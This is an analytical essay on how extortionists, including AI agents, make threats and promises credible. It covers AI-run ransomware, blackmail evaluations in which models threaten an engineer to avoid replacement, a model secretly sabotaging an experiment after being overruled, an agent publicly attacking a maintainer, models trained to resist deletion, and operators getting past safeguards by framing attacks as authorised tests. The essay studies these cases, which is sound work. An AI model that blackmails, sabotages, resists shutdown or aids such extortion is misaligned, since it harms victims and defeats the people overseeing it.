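The new ransom note promises payment instructions and a key within 48 hours of the victim's email. It asks victims to quote a unique ID, which would let the operator match each payment to a machine if the ID is genuine. NotPetya's codes looked similar but were useless. The note also claims that each victim has a unique key, which the operator will permanently delete if the victim doesn't make contact within seven days.

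The deadline is believable only if the first claim is true in a strong sense. ENCFORGE can't send keys to the operator, so the locked key must stay on the victim's machine, and the operator can delete only the private key that unlocks it. If he made a separate version of the program for every victim, he could delete one victim's private key and lose only that ransom. If the same version hit several victims, deleting the private key would leave him unable to sell decryption to any of them. Sysdig examined one version, which doesn't show whether each victim got a separate one. Victims couldn't see whether the operator had deleted the key, so he could also keep it past the deadline and sell it on the eighth day, much as Razy's operators could threaten deletion without doing it.

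Both campaigns used the same contact email, which Clark considers the strongest evidence that one operator was behind them. A shared email is better evidence than a shared name because anybody can sign a letter "BianLian", but a criminal who put someone else's email address in a ransom note would direct victims to a competitor. The program also labels each run with a campaign code, which suggests that the operator was planning for more targets.

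The reused email address could be the start of a persistent identity, since later victims can look it up and learn what happened to earlier ones. So far, they would find Sysdig's report that the first victim's records were beyond recovery. A new address costs nothing, and one with no history would have served the operator better. He may have built ENCFORGE before Sysdig published the old address, or he may not expect victims to search for it.

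To build a good reputation, the operator would need victims who paid, received a working key and told somebody. No public account of either campaign documents a payment, let alone a kept promise. There may have been few chances for a payment. Sysdig's evidence includes the agent's response to text planted for it to read, which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy and that the second campaign may have had no real victim there.

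Any reputation that did develop would belong to whoever reads the mailbox, because the operator could switch to another language model without changing the address, and victims would have no way of noticing. This does not settle whether an AI could earn trust in its own right.

### How much the agent did alone

Sysdig argues, mainly from the attacker's behavior, that a model ran the operation. The code was full of plain-language comments explaining each step, including which databases were likely to bring the highest return. People rarely write such comments in commands they will use once, but language models do so by default. When a login failed, the attacker identified a likely cause, deleted the faulty account and issued a corrected version within 31 seconds. In sessions weeks apart, it also acted on the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the words. It issued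 more than 600 distinct commands in total.

This is strong evidence that no person was typing the commands. Clark also counts the Bitcoin address as evidence of a model at work, but that evidence is weaker because a careless person could have copied the address too. The evidence does not rule out that someone was watching, and it does not show that the model chose to become an extortionist.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, objected that reports of the attack had overlooked the operator. He pointed out to Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, that Sysdig had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but others were using the name for the agent. He thought that a person had directed the model and that the missing key and payment address made that person look like an amateur.

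Clark accepts most of this. According to Сизов, he told CyberScoop that a human had set up and directed the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. Somebody had also given the agent the login for the victim's database, which came from an earlier break-in. CyberScoop reported that the agent had not carried out every step. Sysdig doesn't know which model the agent used. The attacker had collected access keys for several AI companies' models, but Clark later explained that these were part of what was stolen and didn't indicate which model was running the attack.

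The two sides therefore disagree more about how to describe the attack than about what happened. A person decided to commit the extortion and chose the victim, and the agent carried out the technical work.

Who could have kept the bargain matters more to the victim. The agent created the key and lost it, the operator presumably read the email, and the wallet may have belonged to a stranger. Schelling suggested delegating a threat to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. Here the operator delegated both the threat and the means of keeping the promise, apparently without checking that the agent had saved the key he would need to sell. Trend Micro described the result as closer to destruction than to a working extortion scheme.

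### When one person uses an agent against many victims

In an earlier case, a more capable criminal used AI to make an extortion convincing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how he used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic banned his accounts.

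Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote ransom notes quoting exact budget figures and numbers of employees. DigitalMint's Martino had sold ALPHV similar information about what his clients could afford. An agent that can read a victim's accounts may provide some of this information without a corrupt insider, although the accounts won't show what the victim and its insurer are saying to each other. The figures also made the threat more credible, because someone who had never been inside the network would struggle to produce them.

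The promises were much weaker. Anthropic's reconstructions of the notes include a guarantee to delete the data after payment and verify the deletion in some way, but no thief can really provide such proof. Its reconstruction of a "profit plan" for one organisation lists other ways to make money from the same files, such as selling them to criminals or blackmailing individual donors, possibly while extorting the organisation. A victim who paid for silence might then have found that the people in its records were receiving separate demands, as PowerSchool did.

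The criminal also gave each victim a different contact email and a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. Separate addresses help an extortionist keep track of his victims, and they also make it hard for one victim to find out how he treated another. JADEPUFFER's operator kept one address and so lacked that protection.

Speed can also weaken the incentive to keep promises. Suppose that 50 companies with the same unpatched software would each pay 100, that delivering a key costs 5, and that news of cheating takes two weeks to spread. A gang that collects from one company each week would save 10 by cheating the first two, then lose a margin of 95 on each of the other 48, a total of 4,560. An agent that collected from all 50 within two weeks could save 250 by cheating them all, and would lose no payments because every company would have paid before the news spread. The operator would still have reason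 to keep his promises if he expected to find another 50 victims and to use the same name. Clark expects agents to make attacks on old, neglected software almost free, which would increase both the size of such bursts and the supply of later targets.

### Aur0ra and 3AM: AI labour under a human brand

Established gangs can use AI for part of the break-in and leave the bargaining to people. The Aur0ra gang gave agents stolen logins and a list of targets, and the agents searched for passwords and worked towards control of each network. People still handled the initial break-in and launched the ransomware, according to Sophos findings reported in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026). The operators got around the models' safeguards by describing the attacks as authorised security tests.

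The security firm Gambit had already found the gang using Claude through Cursor, a coding assistant, against 10 victims in April and May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* noted that the agent didn't always achieve its objectives. These failures matter less for credibility than JADEPUFFER's did, because victims never see a failed attempt to move through their network, and a person can check the encryption before anyone makes a demand.

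Aur0ra has run a leak site since about April, according to OODAloop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks*. The site later listed three of the organisations whose networks the agents had taken over. As with other gangs' leak sites, these listings are evidence about Aur0ra's threats but not its promises, whether a person or an AI agent stole the data.

In September 2026, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware brand attacked a group of schools in Britain. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu, of the security firm Bitdefender, inferred from the timing of the commands that a person probably chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. After a command failed, the next attempt came within 40 to 101 seconds, whether it changed one detail or rewrote everything, whereas moving to a new task took minutes. But Bitdefender could not identify the model, or rule out that someone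 was copying its suggestions across by hand.

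## Simulated crises and blackmail tests: whether an AI could earn a reputation

In all the cases so far, a person decided to commit the extortion and stood to collect the money. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would have to make threats and promises on its own behalf. No AI has a public record of keeping or breaking such promises, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which language models threaten people or each other.

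### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned from company emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or threaten to expose him. Anthropic then gave other developers' models the same test. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

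Anthropic's researchers said they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. The rates also measure only how often the models made threats. They don't show whether a model would have kept the secret if the engineer had given in, and he would have had no way to make it forget the emails.

The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. According to the company's original report, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since whatever led the model to its conclusion could also have affected whether it blackmailed.

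*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a more direct test on two versions of the open model Qwen. Telling the models that the deployment was real did not clearly change how often they blackmailed, but they had rarely suspected a test to begin with. Instructing them to put results ahead of ethics raised blackmail from 11 to 23 of 60 runs.

A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to put another copy's internal activity into words. When researchers applied it to runs in which Claude had declined to blackmail, some of the descriptions included a sense that the scenario was constructed, although Claude had written nothing of the kind. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's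 behaviour* (2026) points out that suspicion can bias a test either way, because a model may misbehave more freely if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, or behave better than usual if it recognises a test of its ethics.

### Newer models

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation (heise, *Anthropic finds answer*). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the earlier failures mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Training a model on examples of refusing similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15% across three tests. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%.

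A perfect score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for some other models, because Anthropic had trained them on scenarios built like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models. In one simulation, a model working at an AI company had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke such behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

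Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. That is real coercion, but later targets can learn very little from a single incident about what the agent would do if they gave in.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

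The blackmail tests end too soon for anyone to build a reputation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer simulations in which the language models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, and each remembered how the other had behaved on earlier turns.

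The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each one a number, which the models never saw, so that he could measure the gap between signal and action. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini on 50%. Claude's reliability depended heavily on the stakes:

| Level of escalation | Claude did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
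| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

A signal of limited force is both a threat to go that far and an implied promise to go no further. At low stakes Claude mostly did what it had signaled, but at high stakes it usually broke the promise by using more force. The table probably exaggerates this difference, because Payne seems to have sorted turns by the action taken rather than the signal. If Claude announced a nuclear strike and then did almost nothing, that bluff would appear in the "low" row.

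GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. In its four open-ended games against other models, it signalled restraint, acted with restraint, and lost every time. It won six of its eight games with deadlines. In one of these, it announced a step at level 350 on turn 18 but took one at level 80. On turn 19, the last, it announced a campaign of nuclear strikes at level 725 and chose that level. A random accident built into the game then turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and had predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2's earlier conduct was a poor guide to what it would do on the last turn.

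We can't infer from these results how the same models would behave in a real dispute. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and the deadline games also had different stories from the others. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, including one described as unpredictable. A model that deceives its rival in a war game may just be playing well, as a person might when bluffing in poker.

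### How AI agents answer threats

Threats mostly failed in Payne's games. After an action at the nuclear level, which included signals and demonstrations as well as strikes, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. The few threats that worked came from a side that had already shown it would follow through. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

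Language models can also give in to threats too easily. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business that an AI agent represents. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones.

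A surrogate goal is a concern added to an agent to make failed threats less harmful. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a worthless advertisement. Suppose the owner's agent is given the surrogate goal of preventing the company from burning the amount of its own money that the rumours would cost, and cares about this as much as about preventing the rumours. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same cost and the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the company carries out this threat, the restaurant is unharmed.

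The arrangement works only if the company believes that the agent really has this goal. Otherwise, the company will go back to threatening to spread rumours. Even if the company is convinced, it has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent is also slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of giving an agent a surrogate goal. Simply describing the goal in the prompt worked much less well than training the model on examples or having it translate each harmless threat into the corresponding harmful one and respond to that. The translation method had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The training experiments used GPT-3.5 in 2024, so they are better evidence that the idea can work than of how well it would work with current models. The methods also leave a threatener unable to tell whether an agent has a surrogate goal,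 because outsiders can't see its prompt or training examples.

### What would carry an AI's reputation

A reputation is useful only if whatever earned it also controls what happens next. With an AI, the reputation could belong to its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds), one running copy, a persona, or a cryptographic key used to sign its messages.

Weights are a natural choice for what a reputation should attach to, because copies with the same weights and instructions should behave alike. If one copy breaks a promise, that is strong evidence about the others. But a victim usually can't see which weights are running, and a developer can retrain them without changing the model's name. Anyone who judged "Claude" by Opus 4's blackmail rate would badly misjudge its successors. Trusting a retrained model because of its predecessor's good record could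 do more harm.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A good record under one persona may therefore be weak evidence of how the same weights will behave under another.

An AI also needs a reason to care about its reputation, and whether it has one may depend on what it regards as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. The training material expressed no preferences, yet models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete those weights. Models trained to identify with the current running process became 52 points more likely to reject a plan to end it.

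When told about an identical copy running elsewhere, models that identified with their weights described the copy as themselves in 70% of responses, while models that identified with the running process never did. An AI of the second kind has little reason to keep a promise for the sake of later copies, even though people will judge those copies by what it did. The models only stated their choices in short scenarios, so the results don't show that a model would give up anything valuable for its copies.

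A signing key lets recipients detect impostors. The holder signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats such keys as the main basis for trusting an AI agent's identity. If BianLian had used one, recipients of letters in its name could have checked whether the gang had sent them. JADEPUFFER's reused contact address was also evidence of identity, but weaker than a signature.

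But a valid signature proves only that somebody who controls the same key sent both messages. The sender may no longer want the same things, or may be a different AI. An operator can retrain or replace the model and keep the key. Someone can also steal the key, and two copies of an AI that share it can sign contradictory promises.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes making an agent's weights depend mathematically on its private key, so that a public blockchain would reject a different model. This would make it harder to replace the model secretly, but the operator could still stop or seize the agent. The agent could also pursue a different aim under new instructions, even with the same weights.

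Keys and names are also easy to create. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can cheat its customers and start again under a new identity. The agent stays honest only if the gain from cheating is less than the future business it would lose, plus the cost of starting again and any deposit it would forfeit. In the earlier example, a gang's future business was worth 855. If a new name would soon be worth 600 and cost 5 to establish, cheating would pay whenever it brought in more than 260 (855 − 600 + 5). A good reputation also brings larger deals, so the temptation to cheat can grow with it.

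An AI could even fake its track record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one agent registering many identities that vouch for each other, so that it looks like a business with many satisfied customers. Linking every identity to a verified person or company would prevent this, but a misaligned AI acting against its developers would be unlikely to volunteer for such a check.

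If people can't tell AI systems apart, no single system would gain by keeping a promise that went against its interests, as Cartwright and Cartwright showed for strains of ransomware. If one system blackmailed someone, people would also be less willing to trust other systems that had done nothing wrong.

### The last round

Even a perfectly identifiable AI needs a reason to protect its reputation. A ransomware gang has one because it expects to extort other victims later, but an AI that is gaining power might soon need nothing from people. Its discount factor (δ) in the repeated-game condition would then be low.

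An AI with a low δ could still keep small promises. If each later deal brings in a margin of 95, breaking a promise gains the AI 5 and everyone notices a breach, δ only needs to be at least 0.05. But if breaking one promise would gain it 2,000, perhaps because people have given it access to something valuable, it would keep its word only if δ were above about 0.95. An AI that saw a 10% chance each round of needing no further deals would break that promise, however many small ones it had kept.

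Knowing when a series of encounters will end can cause trouble long before the end, as Selten described in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

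The chain would like to deter later rivals by fighting the first one. But in the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The rival in the nineteenth town knows this, and so knows that the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter.

Two papers from 1982, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed that a little uncertainty can restore the threat. Suppose rivals think there is a small probability p that the chain actually prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to imitate that type, because sharing even once would give it away. When n towns remain, including the present one, a rival stays out if

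p > (1/2)<sup>n</sup>.

The 1/2 is the chance of a price war at which a rival that enters would break even on average. If p is 1%, rivals stay out while at least seven towns remain, because (1/2)<sup>7</sup> is about 0.8%. The first 14 rivals therefore stay out without the chain having to fight any of them.

The argument also works for promises. Suppose an extortionist demands 100 from each of 20 victims for files worth 300, and there is a 1% chance that it always keeps its word. A victim breaks even if the chance of getting the files back is one in three, so 1/3 replaces 1/2 in the formula. The first 16 victims pay. An extortionist with no scruples will return the files to at least the first 15, because cheating any of them would reveal that it doesn't always keep its word and end the payments.

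People might well believe there is a small chance that an AI always keeps its promises, since developers try to train models to be honest, though an AI that is already committing extortion gives them some reason to doubt that the training worked. But an unscrupulous AI would build the same early record as an honest one, so people can't tell from the record which they are dealing with.

The calculation also assumes that every round is equally important and that both sides know how many remain. ALPHV's operators apparently paid affiliates until one ransom was large enough to steal. An AI might similarly know that it was about to become independent while people still expected years of further dealings, so they would keep trusting it in what was, for the AI, the last round.

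### Promises written in code

The strongest reason to think an AI could make a believable promise without a reputation is that it is a program, and others can read programs. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. In his model, each player in a game submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

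The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single ordinary game both defect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how Tennenholtz's CliqueBot avoids the last-round problem. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore get 3 each. A player who replaced his copy with a program that always defects would get only 1, because the remaining CliqueBot would defect too. Both players therefore have a reason to cooperate even when there are no future rounds.

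CliqueBot is fragile, since even a harmless difference in the code makes it defect. DupocBot instead searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two DupocBots that can search through long enough proofs will find one and cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Another approach is to simulate the other program and copy its move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that cooperate without simulating with a small probability, which stops them from simulating each other forever.

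Language models can already read simple programs of this kind fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 short programs would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, even after the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code.

Neural networks are much harder to inspect. A victim would need to know that the weights it is shown are the ones running, and that nobody will change them before the AI has to keep its promise. The victim would also need to see the AI's instructions, memory and tools, and be sure that no other copy could act differently. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) assumes that one side can fully see the other's true operating procedures, which an extortionist would be unlikely to allow.

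Even with all of that, the victim would have to work out from billions of numbers what the AI would do. Anthropic tested this on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, auditors who could read descriptions of the model's internal activity found the motive only 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, they found it less than 3% of the time. This is progress, but a victim relying on such an inspection would usually miss a plan to cheat.

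Partial inspection may still help AIs trust each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs limited information about their opponents and found that cooperation increased as the information improved. Two copies of one model might have enough information about each other to cooperate even when a person could not safely trust either. The researchers see this as a danger, because developers often rely on one AI to check another's work, and the two could agree to hide misconduct.

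An AI could also avoid exposing its weights by delegating one promise to a much simpler program that anyone can read. If that program controlled a sum of money, it could reliably pay it out when some condition was met. But like the video sent to PowerSchool, it could not prove that no copies of the stolen data remained.

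## Volt Typhoon and Shai-Hulud: hidden access and automatic retaliation as commitments

An extortionist with no track record can try to make a threat believable by getting inside the victim's systems before demanding anything, or by arranging for harm to follow automatically if the victim resists. Governments, criminals and one resentful employee have tried versions of both.

### Volt Typhoon's footholds

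Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese government. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's first break-ins at infrastructure organisations on Guam and the US mainland to mid-2021. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners confirmed that the group had entered the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations.

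CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* explains why the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, rather than doing ordinary spying. Once the intruders had valid logins, they did little except explore the network. They came back to the same organisations for years to refresh their access, and kept some footholds for at least five years. In one case they had reached a control system, the kind of computer that runs physical equipment, and could have moved on to a second. The American transport security agency, TSA (2024), repeated the agencies' warning that such disruption would endanger people's physical safety and hamper the military.

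China denies involvement and has made no public demand. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the hacking at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as an admission and a warning over Taiwan. If they were right, China used its access as a threat only after the United States had found and publicised much of it.

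### Why hidden access makes a poor threat

An intruder who threatens a power company with a shutdown has to convince it that he can cause one. If he proves it by showing what he can reach, the company's engineers will know where to look and can lock him out before he has gained anything. If he shows nothing, the company may decide he is bluffing, like the Armada Collective.

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay made this argument about states in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). A government can threaten an enemy by parading its missiles, because showing them doesn't make them easier to destroy. But if it reveals a secret way into the enemy's network, the enemy can close it, so such access is more useful in a surprise attack than in a threat.

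Gartzke and Lindsay were most worried about a state that could secretly disable its rival's nuclear weapons. In a crisis, both states would stand firm and expect the other to back down, the rival because it believed its weapons worked and the first state because it knew they didn't. Disclosing this ability might persuade the rival to back down, but the ability would lose its value once disclosed.

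*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, similarly concludes that cyber operations have limited coercive power alone but can add to other kinds of pressure. They argue that a coercive threat works only if the target understands it, believes it, expects the harm to be worse than giving in, and trusts that complying will stop the harm. Cyber operations can fall short on all four conditions. An outage may look like a fault instead of a message, the target may not know who caused it, and the attacker may not be able to predict the damage.

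Ransomware gangs mostly avoid this problem because a victim who learns how the gang got in can keep it from returning but still has encrypted files. Attackers who flood a website with traffic also avoid it, because they don't need access to the victim's network and so have none to lose by showing what they can do.

### Spare footholds and lingering doubt

An intruder who has many ways into a network can reveal one and probably keep his access. Suppose he has ten footholds and reveals one, and the victim's search then has a 70% chance of finding each of the other nine. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7<sup>9</sup>, or 96%. This assumes that the footholds have nothing in common. If all ten depend on the same stolen password, a victim who finds one can close them all. CISA and its partners tried to exploit such similarities by publishing guidance on how to detect Volt Typhoon's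 usual methods.

Volt Typhoon has built spare capacity into the routes it uses to reach its victims. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that since late 2023 the group has hidden its traffic behind constantly changing chains of hacked routers and other devices. It could build a new chain in less than two minutes, and it relied more heavily on these chains after the FBI disrupted one of its older networks in early 2024. Michael Horka of Black Lotus Labs, the research team that found the chains, said there was no single network to take down.

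However, these chains are only routes to the victims, so a new one doesn't restore access to a control system that engineers have disconnected. The group's effort to hide also suggests that it wanted to keep its access for later use more than it wanted anyone to feel threatened.

An intruder could instead demonstrate part of his access by briefly interfering with one site where he is willing to lose it. This resembles a gang's offer to decrypt a sample file, but it proves less. A key that decrypts one file will usually decrypt most of the others, whereas a short outage at one water company is weak evidence of access to another. The demonstration is also an attack, and the victim's government may respond to it as one.

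The intruder's best hope may be that victims can never be sure they have removed him. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, but Horka warned that its observations did not cover all of the group's activity. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say the intrusions also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

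Suppose a utility has just removed an intruder and thinks there is a 50% chance that he has a second way in. It runs a search that would find one 80% of the time, and finds nothing. The chance that he still has access falls to about 17%. If he would certainly use that access to cause a shutdown costing $60 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so paying a $5 million demand could still look reasonable.

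But paying helps only if the intruder then leaves or holds back, and the utility can't confirm that he has left any better than it could confirm that he was there. This uncertainty sustains his threat but makes his promise harder to believe. It also helps bluffers, because anyone who has read about Volt Typhoon can claim to have a hidden foothold, and a search that finds nothing won't disprove the claim.

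### The Shai-Hulud worm

A hidden intruder also risks the victim removing him before he can carry out his threat. A dead-man mechanism is meant to make removal dangerous by causing harm automatically if its owner loses access or stops signalling.

Criminals built automatic retaliation into Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading programs (worms) that steal software developers' login credentials. Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of code that programmers use in their own software, and collected what it stole through GitHub, a site where they store their projects. The software-hosting company GitLab (2025) analysed a new version in November 2025. If an infected computer lost access to both npm and GitHub, this version tried to destroy the user's files so thoroughly that recovery would be nearly impossible. Infected computers could borrow each other's GitHub credentials, so closing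 a single account would not normally trigger the destruction.

GitLab warned that if GitHub deleted all the worm's storage sites at once, or npm cancelled all the stolen credentials, thousands of computers could destroy their users' files at the same time. GitHub owns npm, so one company would have had to decide whether to act, and the people who lost their files would have been its users.

This threat can justify a short delay in acting against the worm, but not leaving it alone indefinitely. Suppose that each infected computer holds files worth $1,000 to its owner, and that leaving the worm alone costs $200 per computer per day in stolen credentials and further break-ins. Waiting a day to warn owners is then worthwhile if it saves the files on more than a fifth of the computers. After five days, though, the worm will have cost as much as deleting all the files would. Both losses grow in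 proportion to the number of infected computers, so infecting more of them doesn't protect the worm any better, and its spread to new victims makes delay more expensive.

GitLab's account includes no warning from the attackers. The mechanism could deter a takedown only once researchers had found and publicised it. American agencies likewise did more than China to publicise Volt Typhoon's access. A later strain of the worm did not wipe files, so whoever made it evidently thought the mechanism was unnecessary.

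### A warning on the token

In May 2026 the attackers announced the threat themselves. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, describes how a group called TeamPCP planted a new version of the worm in code from TanStack, a project whose packages developers download millions of times a week. The worm created an npm token, a credential that lets software log in without a password, in the victim's name. It labeled the token with a warning that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer. The owner would see the warning when reviewing the account's tokens and deciding which to revoke.

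Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes one response to a token theft. A background program checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen token still worked. Revoking the token immediately, the usual first step after a theft, would have deleted all the files in the developer's home directory.

Reports differ on which token triggered the retaliation. Kurmi names the npm token, which carried the warning. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a program that stored and monitored a stolen GitHub token, and comments that the attack "punishes remediation". If the program watched only the GitHub token, the warning was on the wrong one. An owner could have obeyed it and still lost everything by revoking the unlabelled GitHub token as a precaution.

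Owners who knew about the mechanism could defeat it. Kurmi advises isolating the computer and making a full copy of its disk before revoking anything. Isolation might have been risky with the November version, because disconnecting a computer could have cut off both services the worm was checking for. A victim therefore had to know which version had infected the computer.

Obeying the warning wasn't much of a solution either, because an owner who left the token in place let the thieves keep a working login. The attackers asked for no money and offered no way to end the threat.

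The warning soon became easier to fake. According to Akamai, an internet services company, somebody released the worm's full code on 12 May, the day after Kurmi's report. Anyone could then use the label with or without the file-wiping program. *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026) describes a related worm, found that November in a package for the Ruby programming language, that can actually wipe files when someone revokes a stolen GitHub token. As in the signalling game of Meurs and colleagues, real cases make later bluffs more believable.

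### Davis Lu and Jigsaw

Davis Lu had worked as a software developer for an Ohio company for about ten years when a reorganisation reduced his role in 2018. He planted code on its servers that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. In September 2019 the company put him on leave and disabled the account, and thousands of employees around the world could not log in. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of damaging protected computers, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

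Lu's code took revenge on his employer, but it could not have protected his job, because the company did not know about it. If he had told the company, he would have confessed to a crime, and other engineers could have searched for the code and removed it, which is the same problem that Volt Typhoon faces. The code also pointed to its author, because its name was short for a question about whether Davis Lu still had an active account. A mechanism that protects a particular person has to check on that person, which helps investigators work out who built it.

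Jigsaw, the 2016 ransomware that deleted files every hour, by contrast made its threat visible. It showed victims a countdown, and they could watch their files disappear. It also deleted a thousand files if the victim restarted the program, as many people would when trying to remove it. Jigsaw isn't strictly a dead-man mechanism, since it deleted files on a schedule rather than in response to its owner's removal, but the penalty for restarting had a similar purpose.

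Jigsaw's threat was believable, but victims didn't have to give in. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues list it among the many ransomware programs whose technical mistakes let people recover their files without paying. Researchers released a free decryption tool and explained how to stop the deletions, so the countdown could then frighten only victims who didn't look for help.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

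The best-known dead-man mechanism is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership first had to switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the military command, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets to broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

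A secret system cannot discourage an attack, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and the outside world learned of it only after the Cold War. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* had already made fun of this mistake. In the film, the Soviets have built a doomsday machine and not yet told anyone.

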